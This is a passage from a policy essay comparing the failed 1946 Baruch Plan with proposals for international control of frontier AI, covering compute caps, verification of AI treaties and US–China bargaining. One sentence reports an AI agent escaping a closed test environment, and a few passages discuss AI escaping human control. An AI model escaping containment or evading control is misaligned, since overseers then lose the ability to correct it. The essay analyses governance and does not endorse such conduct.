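Although the consortium would have a monopoly on advanced development, it would own much less than the Atomic Development Authority. The Authority was to own the world's uranium, whereas most AI chips would stay with companies under national supervision. The moratorium would therefore depend on the kind of inspection that the 1946 report described as unreliable. The Authority was also to spread its plants among countries to protect against seizure, while Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a single, highly secure site, perhaps in Singapore, or a network of fewer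 than ten laboratories. A single site is easier to guard, but if the host country seized it, no other country would have equal AI capabilities.

Miotti, one of the consortium's designers, also drafted a treaty to limit training compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban all civilian and military AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to regulate those trained with more than 10²¹. A conference would meet at least once a year to revise the thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) credits the treaty to both Miotti and Akash Wasil. *Taking control* (2023) presents the cap and the consortium as parts of one programme, in which the cap prevents a race while the consortium does its research.

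The treaty would impose its ban before most of the controls were in place, as the Gromyko plan would have. Governments would have to report the locations of their large concentrations of advanced chips, but they would only promise to negotiate over independent investigators and an international agency. A country that joined would therefore have to stop its own work while relying largely on what its rivals reported.

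### Proposals since 2025

More recent proposals differ on whether an international body should build advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that might last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks AI much more capable than people would probably escape human control. They believe an international project would not solve this problem, because nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. They would consider a jointly monitored project only as one of the conditions for ending the halt.

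The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². The United States and China would lead it through an executive council. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to these facilities. Owners would still own their chips, but under so much supervision that the arrangement comes close to international custody.

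The research group Forethought is more favourable to a joint project. Its paper *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively prefers one run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, also from Forethought, says that such a coalition would be more feasible than a UN-led project and could not stall in the Security Council, but would have less legitimacy and would probably leave out China. A project without China might make the race worse, much as an Authority without the Soviet Union would have done little to prevent a nuclear arms race in 1946.

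*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* is closer to the original idea of controlling the raw material. It proposes an international organisation to control computing resources, with streamlined decision-making modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority in 1952.

### From uranium to computer chips

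These proposals all treat compute as the point of control, as the American consultants treated uranium. Most parts of the 1946 plan have a rough counterpart in AI:

| Part of the 1946 plan | Counterpart in AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | Advanced chips and the few companies that make them | Many owners already have chips, and using a chip does not use it up |
| Production plants | Large clusters of chips that train models | The same clusters run ordinary AI services |
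| Licensed reactors on leased fuel | Permitted uses of finished models | Anyone who has a model can copy it |
| The line between safe and dangerous activities | A compute threshold | Better methods need less compute |
| The monopoly on weapons research | Control of research into better training methods | Such research has many harmless uses, and its results spread easily |

Chips are in some ways easier to control than ore. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and most of the factories that use them are in Taiwan. An international body could watch a small number of factories instead of surveying the world's geology. But it would also have to account for the chips that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies, police and inspectors would have to search for these, because a rival would not trust voluntary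 reports. A licensed power station would have needed regular supplies of fuel from the Authority, but a chip goes on working for years after its maker has sold it.

Large clusters are a poorer match for the production plants. Under the 1946 plan, any national plutonium plant would have been a violation. A national data centre would not prove a violation, because the chips that train a model can also run it for millions of ordinary users. An international body could avoid this difficulty by owning every large cluster, but it would then be running much of the world's commercial AI. It would have to take over a large existing industry, whereas the Authority would have produced about half the electricity of an atomic power industry that did not yet exist.

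The claim that a monopoly needs less monitoring is weaker if companies keep large clusters to serve their customers, because inspectors still have to check that nobody is secretly training a model on them. The monopoly removes that work only if it also takes over those services. Even then, someone might use many small clusters together for one large training run, a technique called distributed training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training makes it harder to exclude small clusters from inspection.

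The comparison with licensed reactors fails because anyone who obtains a finished model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy them perfectly and run the model without the developer's help. An international body could keep the weights and let people use the model only through the internet, which would be something like leasing fuel. But one theft would end that control permanently. The consultants of 1946 had hoped for a year's warning after a seizure, but a country that stole a finished model could use it as soon as it had enough chips to run it.

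Miotti's treaty bans possessing as well as developing models trained with more than a set amount of compute, but the weights of many models are already public. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the treaty's limit. Anyone can download the model, so governments could not realistically recover every copy.

### What a fixed threshold permits after three years

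Better training methods and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If T is the threshold and g is the yearly improvement in efficiency, then after t years a run at the threshold is equivalent to

T × gᵗ

of training with today's methods. This quantity is called effective compute. If efficiency doubles each year, a fixed threshold permits 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much effective training after three years. To keep it level, governments would have to cut a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.3 × 10²³.

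Annual doubling is at the low end of current estimates. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho estimates the improvement at about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50 times. At 10 times a year, the threshold would permit 1,000 times as much effective training after three years, compared with 8 times under annual doubling. Ho's range gives 8 to 125,000 times.

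Other estimates also vary widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a study of language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate could be far higher.

| Basis for the estimate | Improvement per year | Effective training after three years | Threshold needed to keep it level |
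|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative doubling | 2 times | 8 times | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023, cited by Tadepalli | 2.7 times | 20 times | 5 × 10²² FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 27 times | 4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10 times | 1,000 times | 10²¹ FLOP |
| MIRI's high estimate | 60 times | 216,000 times | 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

If Ho's best guess is right, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² in two years. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues requires neither approval nor monitoring for training runs below 10²² FLOP. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year instead, it would take between four and five years to reach that level.

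A cap might slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from some innovations grow with the size of the training run. Over about a decade, the gains came to more than 3,000 times for large models, but perhaps only 20 times for tiny ones trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. If governments stopped training runs from growing, efficiency might improve less than past trends suggest. But a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is still large enough to benefit from most of the measured gains. Ho also thinks that much of the progress has come from better data, which a limit on compute would not prevent.

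A fixed threshold could still keep an international monopoly ahead, even if outsiders had equally good methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold each year. A monopoly that started at the cap and grew at that pace would use 125 times as much compute as anyone else after three years. But outsiders' models would improve too, and if a certain level of ability is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, they would eventually reach it however far ahead the monopoly was. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that in this case the monopoly's lead would not be enough and the world would also need some form of verification.

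Governments could keep lowering the threshold, as both Miotti's treaty and the consortium plan allow. Each reduction would bring more laboratories and cheaper equipment under control, until the rules covered ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban the research that makes training more efficient. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The consultants of 1946 rejected a complete ban on weapons research partly because it would be hard to enforce. AI research would be harder to police because so much of it has ordinary commercial uses.

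### The case for inspection

Because of the difficulties with ownership, other researchers have asked whether inspection could work better for AI than the 1946 report expected it to work for atomic energy. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival countries could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. It concludes that such checks could be possible, though much of the technology does not exist yet.

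Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer's declared work was what it claimed to be, and that there was no undeclared work in known data centres or hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to collect the evidence:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
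- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

For example, a developer might declare that it had used a cluster for a particular training run. Inspectors could repeat parts of the run on a separate computer that both sides trusted and see whether the results matched. They could then estimate the cluster's total work from the power readings and check whether the declared jobs accounted for all of it. This resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material and has a weakness similar to the one the IAEA faces at large nuclear plants.

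Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. It can perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If inspectors can account for only 97 per cent of them, about 3 × 10²³ remain unaccounted for. Over four months that total would exceed 10²⁴, enough to hide a forbidden training run. Inspectors would need more precise measurements or other evidence, which is why Baker and colleagues want several methods that do not share faults.

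Small clusters would need attention too. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities. At the same speed, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but they could reach 10²², the level at which the proposed agreement begins to require approval, in 18 days.

Inspection would let companies keep their data centres and go on serving their customers, which is a clear advantage over ownership. An international monopoly would shut down developers of large models or take over their work. Inspection could also enforce rules other than a limit on size. For example, a treaty might let developers train large models but require the models to pass safety tests before release, and inspectors could confirm that the model tested was the one the developer had trained.

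It might also ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman described. A sealed device in a data centre could, in principle, analyse the data and report only whether the developer had kept the rules, without revealing its models or code. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this would resolve the conflict, because each government would want to understand the device well enough to trust it, and might then also know how to tamper with it.

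Governments could set up interviews and whistleblower protections fairly soon, but nobody knows how well these would work against a state determined to silence its staff. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They call for pilot programmes and teams that try to defeat the equipment. They also warn that inspection without restraints could expose trade secrets and concentrate power, which are among the objections to a monopoly.

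For now, ownership and inspection require much of the same preparation. An international body would need to know where the chips were before it could take over or inspect the world's large clusters. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore recommend work on tracking chips from the factory onwards, whichever arrangement governments choose.

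## What a country leading in AI could offer its rivals

In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs in the world and the only plants that could make them. No country has a position like that in AI. In late 2026 the best models are American, but Chinese developers are only months behind, and private companies hold the technology in both countries.

### The American lead in late 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of capabilities. On that index, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

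A newer comparison by Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed models on average. The gap between the two countries is probably similar. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire called Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, the best open-weight model and likely the most capable Chinese one.

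The gap looks much wider on some tasks. American and British government institutes tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test in which a model had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the general performance gap at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure may be consistent with the others, because a small difference in scores can represent months of work. Epoch AI's four-month gap, for example, is 8 points, only about 5 per cent of a leading model's score.

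The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, whereas China already has models that American companies want to use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models are widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer can do this by training its own model on a stronger model's answers, so rivals can gain some of the American models' capabilities through ordinary use.

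The lead in compute may last longer. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says in a policy paper that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, partly because of export controls on chips. Anthropic benefits from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, but Brookings also reports that Chinese developers are short of compute because of the controls and a lack of capital. The controls still have large gaps. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, enough to buy roughly 96,000 Nvidia H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

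A lead of a few months could also become more valuable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warns that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. If the pace of progress doubled and China stayed four months behind, the gap on Epoch AI's index would grow from 8 points to 16.

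### Concessions and whether the leader could take them back

Truman's government owned the bombs and plants it offered to give up. An American president today controls chip exports, but would probably need AI companies' consent or a new law to hand over their models or stop their training runs. The companies may not be free to agree on the pace of development among themselves either. Amodei says some useful forms of such coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

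A leader could make at least five kinds of concession:

| Concession | Whether the leader could withdraw it | What the follower might have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models over the internet | Yes, but the follower would keep what it had learned from them | Who uses the models, and for what |
| Model weights | No | How well it protects its data centres |
| Advanced chips | Only future deliveries | Where the chips are and what they run |
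| A share in a joint project | Partly, because staff who left would keep their knowledge | Its own researchers' methods |
| A pause in training | Yes, but the leader could not recover the lost time | Its large clusters, to show that it had paused too |

Access to AI models over the internet is the easiest concession to withdraw, which makes it less attractive to a rival. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reported experts' complaints that Washington was deciding who could use advanced models "on the fly". A country with a good model of its own would not give up much for access that might end without warning.

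A leading country could share its models' weights with a rival, but it could never take them back, and they would not always help the rival much. If the rival is four months behind, the leader's four-month-old model is about as good as the rival's best. To offer something valuable, the leader would have to hand over its newest model.

Chips suit an exchange in small steps better than model weights do. The leader could sell a limited number each quarter in return for inspection of the data centres that received them, and stop if the inspections stopped. It would lose control only of the chips already delivered. Chips are also what Chinese developers most clearly lack.

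A pause could erase most of the leader's advantage. If the leader was seven months ahead and paused for six while the follower secretly continued, it would end up one month ahead. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has already paused once on its own. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI said this came "at a real competitive cost".

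A leader would therefore want proof that the follower was pausing too, and the follower would have to disclose where its large clusters were. China could not take that information back once it had shared it, a problem like the one Wallace saw for the Soviet Union in 1946. If some of China's chips were smuggled, declaring them might show the United States how they got in. The United States could close the route and then abandon the deal. It could also use the list of data centres to choose targets.

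### Agreeing early or using a lead to set terms

Some people want the United States and China to prepare an agreement before either pulls far ahead. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. While neither country knows which will end up ahead, both have a reason to accept rules that protect the loser. Much of the verification technology does not exist yet, so governments that wait for an emergency may have no way to check compliance with an agreement.

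Others want to secure the lead first. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules, and that they should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. On this view, an agreement reached while China is close behind would give it too much influence over the terms.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But keeping the controls would withhold the concession that China probably wants most. He would need to persuade the Chinese government that slower progress and fewer accidents were enough in return, or treat the controls as something to trade later.

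Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities it needs to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI so powerful that none of the country's other strengths or weaknesses mattered.

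America's short lead in AI favours early talks. After Baruch's speech, the UNAEC took more than six months to produce its first report, about as long as the whole American lead. As in 1946, a leader that expects to lose its advantage soon also gives up less by making a deal. Waiting makes more sense if AI research speeds up so much that China falls steadily further behind. But the Chinese government could foresee this, and it might try to steal the models or sabotage the data centres before the gap became too wide.

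### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the leader let others catch up. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues describe a scenario in which governments carry out Plan A, the policy the paper recommends. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. All AI research becomes public, so each country can see what developers are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders and then make slower progress together.

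The countries in the scenario also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side's AI computers are vulnerable to attack by the other. They delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project says it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

Plan A would deal with some of the problems of 1946 without an international owner. Companies would keep their computers, so no country would have to fear a rival gaining control of a world monopoly. If the deal collapsed, the main powers would start from similar positions, which is what the American consultants hoped to achieve by spreading atomic plants among countries. A country could punish a violator by attacking its data centres, without a Security Council vote. A small secret project would offer less of an advantage when the lawful developers were already at the frontier.

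Larsen and colleagues think the leader would give up less than it seems. They do not expect the winner of a race to be far ahead, or people to keep control of the AI it builds. They expect a tiny group to hold enormous power if people did keep control. A government that shared these beliefs would see little value in protecting its lead.

The United States might worry about publishing its research before checking China's compute, because it could not take the research back. If Chinese developers used it in a secret project, the United States would depend on finding and destroying their computers, and hidden chips and copied models might survive an attack. The two governments could reduce this risk by publishing in stages, each after a check on both sides' compute.

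Open research would also help groups that had not signed the agreement, so the plan would still need strong controls on chips. The leading companies would lose much of their commercial advantage and might lobby hard against the plan. Larsen and colleagues call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Their scenario assumes that the United States and China reach a deal, so it can show how the policies might work together but is not evidence that either government would accept them.

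### The proposals of autumn 2026

None of the main proposals made that autumn would transfer control of frontier AI to an international body. President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. Such a channel might keep an accident from becoming a larger crisis, but it doesn't require either country to open a data centre to inspectors or limit a model.

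António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has come closest to proposing international oversight. In September he warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These proposals point towards a system of inspection in which companies would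 keep their models and chips.

Participants at the Barbados summit also suggested regional pools of chips that would give countries access to a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The pools would help countries with little compute without restricting those with the most.

A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.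 Gromyko's draft treaty also had no inspectors, but it did set a deadline.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in late November. He admitted that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

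On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the equivalent figures for his company. The United States and the Soviet Union never managed this kind of small exchange in 1946, though here both companies are American and neither gave up any control. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in a limit based on perplexity. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Developers could therefore stay under the limit and still make their models more capable.

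Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how large this loophole might be. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would apply to them, especially if a cap gave developers a reason to put more effort into the later stages.

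Anthropic has also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides up its compute. Outside evaluators could check such figures, so their access is a form of inspection, but it is voluntary rather than required by treaty. Amodei wants governments to make the other leading companies admit evaluators too. He leaves coordination with China to a later step, which the United States and other democracies would attempt "to the extent this is possible".

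## What AI governance writers conclude from the plan's failure

Writers on AI disagree about whether the failure of 1946 is a reason to try again with better diplomacy or to try something else. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports that dealt mainly with AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. The review excludes works that discussed the comparison without examining nuclear history and those that made no recommendations about AI.

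Critics of the comparison usually object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the technologies are not much alike. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because a government once proposed something similar. Researchers use the Baruch Plan mostly as a warning, though some also cite it to show that radical ideas can get a hearing.

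The evidence for the caution is weaker than one would expect from a review of 43 works. To explain why the plan failed, Hatz relies on two studies, one by Zaidi and Dafoe and one from the research organisation RAND. Most of the 43 works are about later arms treaties, the IAEA or the regulation of nuclear power, and recent authors increasingly focus on these subjects. The review could not show how many researchers think the comparison is useless, because its rules excluded most works that would make that argument. Hatz also describes Niels Bohr's 1944 appeals as a proposal for an international monopoly, although Bohr's memorandum did not specify one.

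### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe are most hopeful about how far a radical plan can get. In 1946 the American government officially proposed a degree of international control that nobody was seriously suggesting for any other weapon. They think this can happen when a technology is extremely disruptive and people feel that ordinary international politics has broken down. Americans had just been through a terrible war, governments were setting up new bodies such as the United Nations, and the public admired the scientists who campaigned for control.

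Much of the support was weak, however. Zaidi and Dafoe pay particular attention to "realists", officials who judged policy mainly by its effect on national power. The plan needed these officials because they held high posts, but they backed it for their own reasons. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic policy. Others expected negotiations to please the public and thought the Soviets would be blamed if the talks failed. Zaidi and Dafoe advise supporters of international control to build broad coalitions and to look for officials close to retirement, who have less to lose. Their main example is Stimson, but he left office too soon to follow up his proposal.

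Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy made American policy worse. In January 1946 a military planning committee drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, when the country had fewer than ten. Groves could win arguments by saying that his opponents had not seen the secret information. Security rules also kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from openly challenging Groves's estimate of how long the monopoly would last. Toby Ord drew a related lesson in a 2022 study that Hatz summarises. Soviet spies had penetrated even Los Alamos, so Ord expects rival AI developers to stay close behind a leader that tries to keep its methods secret. A leader that put off safety research until just before it built very powerful AI would then have little time to do it. Zaidi and Dafoe accept that secrecy can sometimes help, as it did when President Nixon first approached China.

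Scientists had great influence in 1946, but they often lost when politicians turned against them. They had no effective response when Truman gave Baruch control of the policy. The diplomat George Kennan met some of the campaigners that August and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that technical experts may do more good by learning how politics works than by doing slightly more research. They also criticise the experts of 1946 for relying on denaturing, a speculative technical fix, when they could plausibly have foreseen its weakness. This criticism applies to AI, since several proposals for checking compliance with an AI treaty depend on devices that nobody has yet built.

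Offering to cooperate also has drawbacks, even if no agreement follows. Byrnes offended Britain and France by dealing directly with Moscow in December 1945. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, thinks Truman lost bargaining strength by committing himself to international control before getting anything in return. Opening the Soviet Union to foreigners might have weakened its government's hold on power.

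Zaidi and Dafoe warn that these lessons come from a single case, and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Most of the lessons are therefore about how Americans made policy, and are less useful for working out what would persuade a rival government to agree.

Zaidi's later book adds a second case, the campaign in Britain and the United States to put aviation under international control and create an international air force. *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay by a law professor in Singapore (Chesterman 2025), describes the book's account. In 1944 the governments planning the United Nations settled for national forces that the Security Council could call on, but no country has ever concluded the agreement needed to provide them. Because the aviation campaign also failed, the result of 1946 looks less like an accident. But many of the same governments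 were involved in both cases, so together they are not much stronger evidence than one.

### The plan as a model for campaigners

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a small group of non-governmental organisations, launched in December 2024. Its leader, Guerreschi (2025), called in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* for a powerful new intergovernmental organisation to manage the risks of AI and share its benefits. Guerreschi mainly wants to change how countries would negotiate the treaty, using the convention that wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 as a model. Governments would meet in a similar assembly with a deadline, and the United States, China and other powerful countries would have more say than the rest.

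This would avoid the unanimity rule that lets one country block a negotiation, but it would not make a great power accept the result. In 1946 the Americans easily won the votes in the UNAEC, but the Soviet Union still did not accept the plan. An AI treaty that left out either the United States or China would leave many of the leading developers free to carry on. The American constitution could take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, but those states had fought a war on the same side and already shared a congress, so they were much less wary of one another than the United States and China are.

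In January 2025 Guerreschi warned against relying on the United States and China to write the treaty, because other countries would not obey strict rules they had no part in making. By early 2026 the Coalition was campaigning for a treaty led by those two countries, which it called "The Deal of the Century". Guerreschi now argued that no treaty would matter without both of them. Xi Jinping had repeatedly called for global governance of AI, so the main task was to persuade President Trump. The Coalition planned to do this through about a dozen people who might influence him, including Vice President JD Vance, Sam Altman and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. It had written a memo of more than 350 pages on how to approach them. The Coalition had ten member organisations, more than 40 advisers and $60,000 in funding. The communication channel that Trump and Xi agreed on that September was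 far less than the Coalition wanted.

Stimson had also wanted to approach the rival power directly. Nobody knows whether that would have worked, so the failure of the UN talks is only weak support for the Coalition's change of plan.

Guerreschi lists several well-known people as having "called for or endorsed" the Baruch Plan as a model for AI, but describes some of them as doing less than that. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the plan "an important avenue to explore", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom only "referenced the model".

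ControlAI, another campaign group, takes the failure as a reason to begin with something smaller. Its *Cold War to Code War* (2024) attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. The group prefers to start from the example of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed limits on missiles in the 1970s. Each side checked the other mainly with its own satellites and other equipment, so neither had to admit many inspectors. For AI, ControlAI suggests starting with shared technical standards, shared code and outside audits. Later, once countries trusted each other more, an international organisation would pay for safe uses of AI and give its members a say in how fast the technology advanced.

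Starting small is sensible, for the reasons that made smaller steps attractive in 1946, but SALT is an awkward example. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not what a data centre is computing, so even a modest limit on AI training would probably need people or devices inside the buildings. SALT let both sides avoid that kind of access. ControlAI also describes giving up authority over a technology as "largely symbolic", though it would have been much more than that for either side in 1946.

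Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) also suggests that an agency with limited enforcement powers may be more feasible than a monopoly. It adds that a few small changes to history could have spared the world much of the nuclear danger. This seems to conflict with Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion that international control would have needed very different circumstances.

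### Other precedents

In *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), the RAND study that Hatz relies on, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals will not consider an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what a stable balance in AI would be.

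The order of steps gave the Soviets grounds for this complaint. But Stalin had begun his crash programme before he saw any plan, so a fairer offer might have been necessary but not enough. The advice to wait for a stable balance also has a drawback, because the superpowers each had thousands of nuclear weapons by the time they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Some writers start instead from Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), as Hatz describes it, proposes that a group of countries led by the United States commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and jointly restricting the supply of chips and other essentials to countries that do not join. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) starts from the same speech but uses it to argue for clear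 federal rules that would secure American leadership.

O'Keefe's plan could begin without China's consent, which is its great practical advantage over the Baruch Plan. It would also give smaller countries a reason to join, much as American reactors did in the 1950s. But it would do less to restrain China, which already has models only months behind the best and would have little reason to accept terms others had written. Hatz notes that such arrangements risk dividing the world into members and outsiders, an objection India and others made to nuclear safeguards in 1956.

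*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of an international body. According to Hatz, the three adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". As in the *AI 2040* scenario, each side's AI infrastructure would be vulnerable to attack, which should deter both from trying to dominate through superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to strengthen American competitiveness and keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

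Nuclear deterrence discourages governments from using a weapon they already have, but the AI version would have to stop a government from building something. The American monopoly on the bomb did not stop Stalin from building his own. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, one reason the United States did not attack the Soviet programme in the late 1940s was that its planners had immense difficulty choosing targets because they knew so little about Soviet plants. Many officials were so sure of the American lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Large data centres are easier to find than those plants were, but an outsider cannot easily tell how close the developers inside are to a breakthrough. A government that misjudged this might attack too early or too late. Deterrence would therefore need much of the information that an inspection treaty would provide, and governments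 would have to get it by spying.

Chesterman doubts that governments want a strong international body for AI, writing that there is "no appetite for anything remotely as elaborate" as the IAEA. The Authority proposed in 1946 would have been far more elaborate, so his judgment counts even more heavily against a new Baruch Plan. His evidence is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. Secretary-General Guterres had been enthusiastic about an AI agency, but the compact did not mention one and called only for a proposal for a coordinating office. Chesterman himself argued for an international AI agency in 2021, so he is not simply hostile to the idea. Guterres's call for independent oversight in November 2026 does not show that governments have changed their minds.

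### How far the differences matter

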